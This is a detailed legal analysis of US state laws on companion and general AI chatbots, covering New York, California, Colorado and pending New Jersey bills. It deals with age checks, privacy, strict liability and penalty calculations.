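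None of these studies tested whether turning off memory makes users less dependent. It plausibly would, because a companion that remembers a user's troubles feels more like a friend. But memory also makes a tutor or an assistant more useful, so better evidence would matter most for this restriction.

### Do the rules cut teenagers off from useful tools?

The main objection to strict rules is that they take something valuable from teenagers to protect a minority of them. The research the committee cites describes people using companions for comfort during stress or illness, often alongside human relationships. A shy 16-year-old who wants to rehearse a difficult conversation with her father, for example, would get much less help from a chatbot that can't play him.

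This objection applies most strongly to New York's rules. A pupil with dyslexia might have to tell a tutoring bot about it in every session, because dyslexia is arguably health information. A student who asks whether her essay is any good may get a list of strengths and weaknesses but no overall judgment. A company facing a flat ban on flattery may tell its chatbot to avoid all praise, even though honest praise isn't flattery.

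A company can also respond by excluding minors. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after the lawsuits against it but before any of these three laws took effect. Some of those users probably went without a companion, and others may have lied about their age or moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

Article 48's sponsors could reply here too that the laws restrict features, not whole products, so a chatbot can still suggest ways to apologize to a friend. In the farewell study, people stayed longer without enjoying it more, which strengthens this reply.

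The reply is convincing for guilt, romance and false claims to be human. It is weaker for memory and opinions, because the banned feature is often what makes the chatbot useful. California handles memory better by leaving the choice to parents and exempting educational preferences. But teenagers whose parents won't link an account can't get the settings changed, and some of them have the fewest adults to talk to.

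## How must an operator find out a user's age?

Laws that protect minors have to settle what an operator must know about a user's age before the protections apply. Legislatures have three main options:

- **Actual knowledge:** the duties begin when the operator in fact knows that the user is a minor, for example because a parent has told it.
- **Reason to know:** the duties begin when the facts would lead a reasonable operator to conclude that the user is a minor.
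- **A duty to find out:** the operator must use some method of age assurance, whether or not it suspects anything.

Suppose a boy mentions his eighth-grade teacher while asking a chatbot for help with homework. The operator has reason to know that he is a minor, but under an actual-knowledge standard it could argue that nobody at the company read the message. Neither California's SB 243 nor New York's Article 48 specifies whether a company "knows" what a user has told its software. Courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it, but a company that never asks about age has a better defense, so an actual-knowledge standard gives operators a reason not to ask.

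None of the laws in New York, California or Colorado uses "reason to know" as its trigger. SB 243 relies on knowledge alone, and the newer laws also require operators to find out a user's age.

| Law | What the operator must do about age | If the user's age remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Nothing | Same duties for everyone |
| California, SB 243 | Nothing | No duties specific to minors |
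| New York, Article 48 | Check before providing restricted features | No restricted features |
| California, Adam's Law | Determine age, or protect everyone as a child | Protections for children |
| Colorado | Estimate age | Probably no duties specific to minors |

### Why New York's law means checking everyone

Article 48 lets an operator provide "unsafe" features, such as personal opinions, to a user in New York only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. The article defines a covered minor as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. Without the requirement to use a permitted method, an operator could ignore age until somebody raised it.

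| User | What has happened | May the operator provide the features? |
|---|---|---|
| A woman of 40 | No age check | No |
| A woman of 40 | She passed a check | Yes |
| A boy of 15 | He passed a check by mistake, and the operator doesn't know | Yes |
| A boy of 15 | He passed a check by mistake, but his mother then proved his age to the operator | No |

The 40-year-old is not a covered minor, but the operator still can't give her the features until it has checked her age. An operator that wants to offer the features to all its users must therefore check all of them. It can avoid this by removing the features for everyone, or by starting everyone on a restricted version and checking only the people who ask for more. The second option would probably be the most practical.

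The Business Council, a New York business group, opposed an earlier version of the bill in its memorandum *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It objected that the age rules set "two conflicting standards", arguing that a law based on actual knowledge should not also require operators to verify everyone's age.

The best reply is that the age check determines what an operator must do before providing a feature, while the knowledge standard determines what happens if the check was wrong. An operator that used a proper method but was fooled by a 15-year-old has not broken the law, though it must withdraw the features once it learns his age. Without the knowledge standard, it would be liable for every minor who got past a reasonable check.

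The legislature evidently meant operators to determine a user's real age, because the article's interim rules refer to determining a user's "minor or adult status". A court would probably read the article that way. Its literal wording, though, requires an operator to determine only that the user is not a "covered minor", meaning someone the operator already knows to be under 18. An operator could do that by checking its own records, which would make the age check pointless.

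The Business Council has a stronger argument about the effect on adults. It complained that the bill would require them to complete an age check before using standard AI functions, and the enacted law does require this for functions such as giving opinions and remembering personal matters. However, this is an objection to the policy and does not show that the law contradicts itself. The group also cited SB 243 as a law that protects minors without checking everyone's age, but this example is now much less persuasive because California has since decided to replace those rules with Adam's Law.

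### New York's interim rules

The permitted methods are those allowed under Article 45, New York's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, and its regulations. The state attorney general proposed age assurance regulations under that law in September 2025. If final regulations are not in effect when Article 48 starts on January 1, 2027, operators must follow the interim rules in Article 48 itself. Under the text printed by the New York State Senate, these require an operator to:

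- use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps as little information as possible
- accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor
- offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't need government identification or lets the user remain anonymous to the operator

Ticking "I am over 18" is therefore not enough to unlock the features, but a user who ticks "I am under 18" needs no further check. This makes sense because few adults would lie to get a more restricted chatbot.

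LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that one of the methods an operator offers must not rely on government-issued identification. The law's text is slightly looser, because an operator could offer two methods that both use identity documents if, in one of them, an outside company checks the document and tells the operator only that the user is an adult. The operator must also let users choose a method rather than put each user through several.

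An operator must delete the information it collects to determine a user's age immediately after the attempt, unless another New York or federal rule requires it to keep the information. It must not use the information for anything else. An operator can presumably still record that an account belongs to an adult, since otherwise it would have to repeat the check at every visit. But once it has deleted the photograph or document, it may have trouble showing the attorney general that it checked a particular user properly.

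### California's choice

Adam's Law gives operators two options, according to the text on GovBuddy. They can determine each user's age under the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), or they can give everyone the protections for children, including time limits, and relax the default settings only for users they actually know are adults.

AB 1043 moves the question of age from the app to the device. The steps are roughly as follows:

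1. Someone sets up an account on a phone or computer and enters the user's age or birth date.
2. The operating system or app store converts this into an age bracket, such as 13 to 15.
3. When the user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request the bracket.
4. The developer receives the bracket but not an identity document or a photograph.

Governor Newsom signed AB 1043 in October 2025, and it applies from January 1, 2027. A developer that receives a signal under the act counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, so it can't ignore a signal that the user is 14 and later claim it didn't know.

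The signal is reliable only if the person who set up the device entered the user's real age. A Colorado General Assembly fiscal note describes the California system as "age attestation", meaning that someone declares the age without having to prove it. This works well when a parent sets up a child's phone honestly, but not when a 14-year-old sets up her own phone with a false birth date or uses a tablet that her father registered for himself.

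An operator that chooses the device signal will find that some users have none, perhaps because they reach the chatbot through a browser. For those users, the operator must rely on an age determination under California's 2024 law on addictive feeds, which requires it to determine reasonably that the user is not a minor.

An operator probably can't rely on the same signal in New York to show that a user is an adult. If the user entered the birth date, the signal is a self-declaration, which the interim rules do not accept from someone claiming to be an adult. If a parent entered it, it isn't the user's own declaration, but the app may be unable to tell who entered it. An operator can rely on a signal that the user is a minor, because New York accepts that claim without further proof.

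### Colorado's duty to estimate

Colorado requires an operator to estimate users' ages with "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods", according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law. The duty covers people who have or open an account, and other users. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff say the operator must estimate an "age or age range", so it does not need an exact birth date.

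An operator could use the word "or" to argue that asking users to type in a birth date is enough, because websites have done this for decades and it is therefore a generally accepted method, even if it doesn't work very well. The attorney general could answer that nobody accepts it as a way of estimating age, because it only records what the user claims. The attorney general's argument seems better for a romance app, where a teenager has an obvious reason to lie.

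Another weak point in the act is that operators must estimate a user's age, but the duties toward minors apply if an operator "knows" that the user is under 18. If software puts the chance that a user is a minor at 70%, the operator could deny that it knows. The version that the House amended in April 2026 also covered an operator with "reasonable certainty", but the official summary of the enacted law doesn't mention that phrase. A court would still have good reason to treat a confident estimate as knowledge, since the duty to estimate would otherwise achieve very little.

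Colorado is therefore more lenient than New York toward an operator that is unsure of a user's age. A user whose age is unknown can't have the restricted features in New York but probably gets the adult version in Colorado.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft regulations define age categories: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 and 17, 18 to 24, "over twenty-five", and a category for accounts where age is irrelevant, such as organizations' accounts. The adult categories appear to omit people who have just turned 25, presumably by mistake, but this doesn't affect who counts as a minor.

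Colorado has passed a version of California's device law. App developers must request an age range from the operating system and use it to comply with other laws, unless they have reliable evidence that the user's age is different, according to a summary by legislative staff (Vivek, 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*). The law starts in 2028 (Recording Law, 2026, *Colorado Signs Device-Level Age-Check Law (SB26-051)*), so chatbot operators will need another way to estimate age in Colorado for at least the first year of the state's chatbot law.

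### How often age checks are wrong

Operators that can't rely on a device signal can inspect an identity document, estimate the user's age from a photograph of their face, or infer it from how they write and behave. A document is the most accurate of these if it is genuine and belongs to the user. The other two methods produce estimates, and neither New York's interim rules nor the summary of Colorado's act sets a maximum error rate.

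A social media bill in the Colorado General Assembly (2025) called for systems designed to identify minors with at least 95% accuracy. That figure was a target, not a test result, but an example shows what such an error rate would mean. Suppose a chatbot has 90,000 adult users and 10,000 minors, and its age check is right for 95% of each group. The check would wrongly treat 4,500 adults as minors and 500 minors as adults. Nearly a third of the 14,000 people it classified as minors would be adults.

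Age-estimation software rarely mistakes a 50-year-old for a child but often misjudges people close to 18. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested six programs that estimate age from faces. On one set of visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014. Accuracy also varied with sex, image quality and region of birth.

The table shows what an average error of 3.1 years would mean for people of different ages. It assumes the errors follow a bell curve around the person's true age and are equally large at every age.

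| True age | Chance of being judged 18 or over | Chance of being judged 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 13½ | 12% | Under 1% |
| 17½ | 45% | 3% |
| 20½ | 74% | 12% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 90% |

With a cutoff of 18, nearly half of 17½-year-olds would pass as adults. Newer programs probably do better, and some may be more accurate for teenagers than for older people, but no program can reliably distinguish someone a month under 18 from someone a month over.

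An operator can let fewer minors pass by asking for further proof from everyone the software estimates to be under 25. In this example, only 3% of those aged 17½ would then pass without further proof. But 88% of people aged 20½ would need a second check, and many of them would probably end up showing identification.

### The privacy cost

Age checks collect information from adults to protect minors, and the privacy risk is greater for a chatbot than for most websites. People tell companion chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and sexual interests. If an operator also holds a user's identity document, a breach could link those conversations to a name and address.

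In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attack on one of its customer service vendors may have exposed the government ID photos of about 70,000 users. The vendor used the photos to review disputes about users' ages.

New York's deletion rule would greatly reduce this danger if companies follow it, because thieves can't steal a deleted document. Users would still have to trust the company during the check, and they can't see whether it deletes anything afterward. Some adults may go without the features instead. For instance, someone who uses a chatbot to talk about an abusive partner might reasonably not want to upload a driver's license first.

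The device signal reveals far less. According to Recording Law, Colorado's version has the operating system pass an age bracket to apps, so each website doesn't have to collect an uploaded ID. But a teenager can defeat the signal with a false birth date. Inferring age from conversations doesn't require a document either, but the operator has to analyze private messages. California's option of treating everyone as a child requires no age data at first, though adults who want longer sessions will have to give the operator some evidence of their age.

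In its *Comments for the Record on Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, asked Colorado for practical methods of estimating age that would protect privacy and free expression. The privacy specialists at FPF wanted Colorado's rules to be flexible and interoperable, which could let an operator use one method in several states.

How much privacy users should give up for an age check depends on what the check protects minors from. Sexual role-play justifies a strong check, because it could seriously harm a child and an adult can decide whether the feature is worth the trouble. It is much harder to justify asking a 40-year-old for a face scan before a chatbot may tell her which of two cover letters it prefers. New York requires the same standard of check for both. The attorney general might be able to allow lighter methods for less dangerous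 features when writing rules for Article 48, but the interim rules don't make that distinction.

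## What is the law in New Jersey, and what would its pending bills change?

New Jersey has no statute on companion chatbots. Operators must follow more general laws on bots, consumer fraud and dangerous products, none of which requires a crisis protocol. Several bills would change this. Unlike the laws in New York, California and Colorado, the most ambitious bill, A5607, would make chatbot companies liable for injuries to users even if the companies had been careful.

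### The laws that already apply

New Jersey's closest equivalent to a chatbot disclosure law is a statute on bots, in force since July 19, 2020, according to the law firm Orrick. *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* applies to anyone who uses an online bot to communicate with a person in the state in connection with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, or to seek support for a candidate, party or public question in an election. The person using the bot must clearly disclose it at the outset. Unlike California's 2018 bot law, the statute doesn't require intent to deceive.

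The penalty is $2,500 for a first offense, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each one after that. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop the violation, but the statute doesn't give users a right to sue.

A shop's help bot that recommends products must therefore identify itself, but a companion that only chats about the user's day need not. A companion that suggests a premium subscription an hour into a conversation is a harder case. The notice must come at the outset and need not be repeated, so an operator whose chatbot might make such a suggestion would be safest disclosing at the start of every conversation.

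New Jersey's Consumer Fraud Act prohibits deceptive and unconscionable practices in selling goods and services. Penalties go up to $10,000 for a first offense and $20,000 for later ones, according to BillTrack50 (2024). An operator could break this law by advertising its companion chatbot as safe for teenagers when its own tests showed otherwise. But the act covers misleading sales, not unsafe conversations. People who sue under it must have lost money or property, so a family would have trouble using it to sue over a death.

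Product liability law fits injuries better. New Jersey, like most states, lets an injured person sue over a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists the usual claims as design defects, manufacturing defects, and missing or ineffective warnings. It remains unsettled whether a chatbot is a product or a service that supplies words.

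In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its messages. That ruling doesn't bind New Jersey's courts, and the distinction is hard to apply when the harm comes from what a chatbot tells someone.

### Does the Kids Code Act cover chatbots?

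Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the New Jersey Kids Code Act on August 11, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *New Jersey Enacts Children's Online Safety Package, Including New Design Code Requirements* (2026), the act's requirements begin on September 1, 2027.

Official and press summaries leave it unclear whether the act covers chatbots. The State of New Jersey's *New Laws Establish an Age-Appropriate Design Code and Social Media Research Center* says the act applies to "certain online service providers", which could include chatbot companies. But many of the protections it lists, such as safeguards for contact between minors and adult users, suit social media. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gov. Sherrill targets ‘big tech’ with new law* describes the whole act as restrictions on social media platforms. Neither mentions chatbots. The act therefore seems more likely to cover a chatbot inside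 a social network than a stand-alone companion app.

If it does cover companion apps, it would restrict when they can contact minors. The Inquirer reports that platforms may not send minors notifications between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on school days. Parents and the attorney general could sue, and a court could award $5,000 per violation or three times the harm suffered, whichever is greater. Neither account mentions a duty to disclose AI or to respond to talk of suicide, so even a broad reading would probably not require either.

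### Bills on companions and disclosure

Some of New Jersey's bills resemble New York's Article 47. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 4732* (2026) would require operators of AI companions to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A4732* (2026) lists a penalty of $15,000 per violation. The bill cleared its first committee on March 16, 2026, six days after it was introduced, and moved to a second.

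A5272 and its Senate counterpart, S4474, would set "safety requirements" for companion operators, according to LegiScan's *NJ S4474* (2026). Based on the bills' title, they are the most likely of the pending bills to include a crisis protocol. A2710, which concerns AI that simulates relationships, would let people sue for emotional, financial or relational harm and make it consumer fraud to intentionally deceive someone into believing that such an AI is human, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

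S3668 is broader because it would apply to any business that uses AI to communicate with consumers online. It would require the business to tell consumers how to reach a human, including the days and times when one is available. This would help a customer with a billing dispute more than it would help someone who has become attached to a companion chatbot.

In June, *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026) suggested that regulatory change "may be imminent" because several of the AI bills introduced on March 10 had left committee. A4732 was one of those bills, but it had not become law by early December.

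| Bill | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| A2710 | Regulate AI that simulates relationships | Referred to committee, January 2026 |
| S3668 | Require notices when AI communicates with consumers online | Introduced, February 2026 |
| A4732 | Require companions to disclose that they are not human | Sent to a second committee, March 2026 |
| A5272 and S4474 | Set safety requirements for companion operators | In committee, June 2026 |
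| A5090 | Penalize generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harms | Committee hearing without a vote, October 2026 |
| A5607 | Treat chatbots as products and restrict the use of chat logs | In its second committee, November 2026 |

### What A5607 would do

A5607 is based on a model bill, a template that legislators in any state can adapt. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, released the model bill in early 2026, and more than 70 organizations have endorsed it, according to EPIC. The groups argue that chatbots are "products, not people", and that their makers should be liable for injuries, as the maker of a faulty airbag is. An Illinois bill, HB 5044, uses only the model bill's liability section, according to EPIC's testimony for that bill (2026).

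New Jersey's A5607 would cover far more than companion chatbots. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reported that the bill would apply to customer service, productivity and general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. Both a chatbot's developer and any business that makes it available would count as providers. A company that only licenses its model to others seems to fall outside the operator definitions in New York, California and Colorado, but A5607 could cover such a company if it developed the chatbot.

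The bill's official statement, which Pizarro (2026), in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*, reprinted, also lists rules on data and safety. A provider would have to:

- never sell a user's chat logs, and delete them after two years unless the law requires it to keep them
- observe limits on using chat logs and personal data for advertising and profiling
- let users download their own chat logs at any time
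- assess the chatbot every month for risks of harm to users, and reduce those risks under rules from the attorney general

According to Giella, the bill would also stop providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice. A chatbot could presumably still explain what a lease clause means, but its provider could not present the explanation as a lawyer's opinion.

Each violation would carry a civil penalty of $5,000. Users harmed by violations of certain provisions could also sue for the greater of actual damages or $5,000 per violation, plus attorney fees and court costs. If a company sold the chat logs of 1,000 users and a court counted each user as one violation, the civil penalty alone would be $5 million.

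The official statement doesn't list a crisis protocol or a notice that the chatbot isn't human. Fairplay's model bill, the *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), describes a clear notice that chatbots are not human, and design requirements tied to suicidality, compulsive use and emotional dependence. New Jersey's attorney general could perhaps require a crisis protocol through the rules on reducing risks. The threat of lawsuits would also give companies a reason to adopt one, but a direct legal requirement might serve users in danger better.

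On October 19, 2026, the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee approved A5607 by five votes to one, with one abstention. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It was still there in mid-November, and there is no sign that it had moved by December 5. It must still pass that committee, the full Assembly and the Senate to reach the governor. The legislative session runs through 2027, so the bill will not lapse at the end of this year.

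### One injury under negligence and strict liability

Suppose Dana asks a hardware store's chatbot how to clean a stained bathtub. The store built the chatbot on a model from a large AI developer, tested the chatbot on thousands of dangerous questions, corrected the errors it found and monitored complaints. The chatbot still tells Dana to mix bleach with an acidic descaler. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and she spends two nights in the hospital.

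Under negligence law, Dana would have to prove that the store failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. She would probably lose, because the store was careful. She would have a much better case if two earlier customers had reported the same answer and the store had ignored them.

Under ordinary strict liability, the store could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful, but Dana would have to prove that the chatbot was a product and that it was defective. She could compare the answer to a cracked bottle that slips past a factory's inspectors, since the store intended the chatbot to refuse such requests and this time it didn't. The store would reply that her chatbot wasn't defective because every customer used the same software. Dana might then have to show a defect in the design, for example that a simple filter for chemical mixtures would have prevented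 the answer. The store could also argue that words aren't a product.

A5607 would settle that last argument in Dana's favor by treating chatbots as products in product liability cases. She could sue the store even though it had taken all reasonable care. She might also be able to sue the AI developer, since a provider could be liable even if it hadn't distributed the chatbot to her directly.

| Rule | What Dana must prove | Likely result |
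|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused her injury | She loses |
| Ordinary strict liability | A defective product that caused her injury | Uncertain |
| A5607, if she must prove a defect | A defect that caused her injury | She has a good chance |
| A5607, if she need not prove a defect | That using the chatbot caused her injury | She wins |

The last two rows differ because the official statement can be read two ways. Treating a chatbot as a product "for the purposes of a product liability action" suggests that the usual requirement to show a defect still applies. But the statement also describes a duty to ensure that use of the chatbot "does not cause injury to a user", which doesn't mention defects. According to its synopsis, the Illinois General Assembly's bill, *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), would make a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user" through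 the chatbot, even if the provider took reasonable care.

Without a defect requirement, the bill would impose much broader liability than the law on airbags and phone chargers does. A man who sprained his ankle while following a sensible running plan from a chatbot could argue that the chatbot caused his injury. A court might avoid that result by reading a defect requirement into the bill or interpreting causation narrowly, but the legislature could prevent the dispute by stating the requirement expressly.

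Strict liability would help less in cases like those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Their families would not have to prove that a company was careless, but they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death. A company could point to the user's earlier illness or other events in his life. The duty protects only users, so someone attacked by a chatbot's user might not be able to rely on it, even though EPIC's written testimony, which Giella quotes, included violence against others among the harms of chatbots.

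### A5090 and the defense of reasonable efforts

A5090, the GAI Accountability Act, would give companies the defense that A5607 denies them. Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2026. According to Giella, a generative AI platform that failed to stop certain kinds of harmful conduct, such as offenses against children, would face a civil penalty of $20,000 for each violation. A company that had made reasonable efforts to prevent the violation would have a defense.

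A careful company would therefore face less risk under A5090 than under A5607, even though A5090 carries the larger penalty. If a chatbot helped an adult write messages to lure a child, the company could defend itself under A5090 by showing that it had strong filters and updated them regularly. The same evidence would not protect the company under A5607 if the chatbot injured one of its users.

An Assembly committee discussed A5090 and two other Macurdy bills on October 19 but did not vote on A5090. A5089 would require disclosures for certain AI-generated content, and A5275 would require certain AI developers to make disclosures to the attorney general.

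### The arguments over liability

Assemblyman Joe Danielsen, a Democratic sponsor of A5607 and chair of the committee that approved it, argued that treating chatbots as products would make providers take care not to injure users. Beverly Brown Ruggia, speaking for the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey Citizen Action, told the committee that the public could not rely on promises from technology executives.

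Assemblyman Antwan McClellan, a Republican, voted against the bill. Pizarro reported that another Republican, Paul Kanitra, spoke of cavemen trying to stamp out a fire they hadn't discovered, and then abstained. Assemblywoman Carol Murphy, a Democrat, voted yes but admitted to "certain reservations". Questions also remained about the bill's geographic scope.

The industry has argued in more detail against the Illinois bill, and most of its arguments also apply to A5607 because both bills come from the same model. NetChoice argued that the same chatbot output can help one person and harm another, and that no company can predict every failure before release. It concluded that strict liability would expose companies to unlimited claims over harms they could not foresee, and that fraud and negligence law already deal with real wrongdoing.

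The unpredictability of chatbots also supports the other side. If nobody could have foreseen the answer that injured Dana, negligence law would leave her to pay for her own treatment. The store and the developer earn money from the chatbot, and they can insure against such accidents more easily than she can. NetChoice's objection is much stronger if A5607 doesn't require a defect, because companies would then pay even for injuries that a better design couldn't have prevented. A small shop might then remove its chatbot, which wouldn't make a sound running plan any safer.

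Jack Ramirez, an analyst for the New Jersey Business and Industry Association, made a related argument about cost at the hearing on Macurdy's bills. He thought the rules would be "detrimental" to small and medium-sized AI companies, according to *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models* (Seewald, 2026). He wanted one federal framework and warned that some companies might stop offering products in New Jersey. He was most concerned about the disclosures in A5275, so his testimony is weaker evidence about A5607.

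Macurdy replied that companies would adopt stronger safeguards if civil liability threatened their profits. That is plausible for a large company that has neglected safety, but it doesn't address the concern about small firms. Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* quotes EPIC making a similar case for A5607, arguing that many major chatbot companies have repeatedly failed to put safety before profits.

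Ross Barnes, a British AI consultant whom Giella interviewed, expected companies to design for the strictest state's standard rather than make a different product for each state. His prediction is reasonable for notices and limits on chat logs, which a company can apply everywhere. It is less plausible for strict liability, because no design can guarantee that a chatbot will never injure anyone.

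A5607 could also both strengthen and weaken privacy. It would limit what companies do with conversations, but a company liable for injuries would have more reason to monitor those conversations for danger. The two-year limit on chat logs would reduce the risk from a data breach, but a New Jersey family that learned of a harmful conversation after two years might find that the company had already deleted the evidence. California's Adam's Law, by contrast, will require operators to keep some records of children's crises for at least three years.

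## Who enforces the laws, and what can a violation cost?

California is the only one of the three states whose chatbot laws let an injured user sue. New York leaves enforcement of both its laws to the state attorney general, and Colorado's act creates no new right for users to sue. The maximum civil penalties range from $5,000 to $25,000, but the laws count violations so differently that the same 30-day fault could cost an operator less than half a million dollars under one law and tens of millions under another.

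| Law | Who can sue | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Attorney general | A missing notice or an inadequate crisis protocol | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, Article 48 | Attorney general | An unsafe feature provided to a known minor, or to anyone whose age the operator had not checked | Up to $25,000 per violation, damages, restitution, profits and court orders |
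| California, SB 243 | An injured person | An injury that the violation caused | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; legal fees; court orders |
| California, Adam's Law | Public prosecutors | A negligent or intentional violation | Up to $5,000 (negligent) or $15,000 (intentional) per affected child |
| California, Adam's Law | A child, or a parent acting for the child | Actual harm from a violation of certain duties | Actual damages, legal fees and court orders |
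| Colorado | Attorney general | A violation and, for the rules on minors, knowledge that the user was a minor | Apparently up to $20,000 per violation |

### New York's attorney general

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) allows the attorney general to sue anyone who has violated Article 48 or "is about to" do so, even if no child has been hurt. A court can order the operator to remove the feature, return customers' money, give up its profits and pay damages, in addition to any penalty.

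The court can also order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. This could hurt an AI company far more than a $25,000 penalty, because it might have to retrain a model that took months to build. But it is unclear when the remedy would apply, since Article 48 mostly regulates what a chatbot says, not how the operator collects data. If a chatbot pretended to love a girl and she confided in it, the attorney general could argue the operator had obtained her messages unlawfully. The argument is weaker for photographs from age checks, because an operator that kept them would have broken the deletion rule but could say it had obtained them lawfully.

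Under Article 48, a court must also hold an operator's related companies liable if they structured the group to unreasonably avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. For example, they might put the chatbot in a subsidiary with no money. The article is less effective against individual executives because it defines a "responsible party" to include anyone who controls an operator's compliance, but never uses the term again.

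Article 47 relies on a daily penalty. At $15,000 a day, a year-long violation would cost about $5.5 million, which would ruin a small startup but be minor for a company with billions in revenue.

### California's prosecutors and families

SB 243 names no public enforcer, so its enforcement depends mainly on private lawsuits. Prosecutors could probably also enforce it through California's unfair competition law, as they can with the 2018 bot law.

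Both public prosecutors and private parties can enforce Adam's Law. According to the text on GovBuddy, the public prosecutors who enforce the unfair competition law can also sue for penalties under Adam's Law. They include the attorney general, district attorneys and the lawyers of some large cities. The office that wins a penalty keeps it, but the attorney general's share goes into a state enforcement fund. This gives local prosecutors a reason to take cases, and perhaps to prefer cases against companies that can pay.

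A violation without negligence or intent carries no civil penalty. If an unforeseeable fault disabled a well-tested app's time limits for one night, the attorney general could still ask for an injunction. Adam's Law does not give operators time to fix a violation before a prosecutor sues, and passing an audit is not a defense.

Children can sue over only some of the law's duties:

- the crisis protocol
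- usage reminders and other safeguards
- the default settings that only a parent can change
- the notice that the chatbot is AI
- the measures against behavior such as romance, flattery and encouraging self-harm

Under Adam's Law, only a prosecutor can take action against an operator for skipping its risk assessment, failing to determine users' ages or selling a child's personal information.

In a private suit under Adam's Law, financial harm must also exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. If a chatbot persuaded a boy to spend $600 on gifts to keep their relationship going, his parents could not sue for the $600 alone, but a prosecutor could still seek a penalty.

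Adam's Law weakens minors' remedies in one respect. Under SB 243, a minor injured because the operator failed to provide the break reminders can recover at least $1,000 per violation. Adam's Law replaces those reminders with its own safeguards, but minors can recover only actual damages for violations of those safeguards. Minors can still use SB 243 to enforce the duties that it keeps, such as the general crisis protocol, because Adam's Law adds to other remedies.

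### How Colorado's penalty grew

Colorado's penalty is harder to establish because the legislature changed it several times. The bill as introduced set a penalty of $1,000 per violation instead of the higher one in the state's Consumer Protection Act. A later version, summarized by Bill Sponsor, raised the amount to $5,000 and counted each unlawful chatbot output as a separate violation. A Colorado General Assembly fiscal note dated May 4, 2026, still included the $5,000 figure.

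The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law mentions no special penalty. Healthier Colorado (2026) said on the day of the signing that violations would cost $20,000 each under the Consumer Protection Act, with no cap on the total. This is probably right, because the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) places the chatbot law in part 17 of that act. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the same $20,000 maximum for SB 26-189, the law on automated decisions in the same part.

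Colorado legislators seem to have quadrupled the maximum penalty per violation by removing the special penalty. They also seem to have dropped the rule that counted each output separately, which could make the total much lower. The state's Legislative Council Staff expected no revenue from the final law, so they evidently did not anticipate large penalties.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets several enforcement rules for the chatbot law. It makes any violation of part 17 a deceptive trade practice and gives enforcement to the attorney general. It creates no new private right of action but preserves existing claims, including those under product liability law. A family could therefore still sue over a dangerous chatbot, but not under the Chatbot Safety Act.

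SB 26-189 also gives some companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. A chatbot operator probably does not get this grace period, because it applies to a "developer or deployer", and the act defines both in terms of automated decisions about matters like jobs and loans. An operator could argue that legislators meant to include everyone covered by part 17, but that reading fits the wording poorly. Developers and deployers lose the guaranteed grace period if they violate the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision expires in 2030.

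For the rules on minors, the attorney general must also consider what the operator knew. The proposed rules describe how the department would decide whether an operator "willfully disregarded clear and convincing information" that a user was a minor. An operator that ignored strong evidence of a user's age would therefore have trouble arguing that it didn't know.

### One fault under five laws

This example assumes that a faulty update turns off a safety layer in a companion app for 30 days in late 2027, when all five laws apply. Without that layer, the app doesn't show the notice that the chatbot isn't human, and nothing stops the chatbot from claiming to be human. In each state, the fault affects 1,000 minors who use the app every day, and the operator knows their ages. The chatbot is convincing enough to mislead a reasonable person.

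The table shows the maximum under a narrow and a broad way of counting violations. It leaves out adults and any damages above the statutory minimum.

| Law | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | $450,000: 30 days | $450 million: each minor on each day |
| New York, Article 48 | $25,000: one unsafe feature | $750 million: each minor on each day |
| California, SB 243 | $1 million: one violation per minor | $30 million: each minor on each day |
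| California, Adam's Law, if negligent | $5 million: one violation per child | $150 million: each child on each day |
| Colorado | $20 million: one violation per minor | $600 million: each minor on each day |

The narrow count is the better reading of Article 47, because the penalty is already set "per day". For Article 48, the most natural figure is $25 million, which lies between the two in the table. The article makes it unlawful to provide unsafe features "to a covered user", which suggests one violation per user. The operator would reply that it had provided a single defective feature to everyone.

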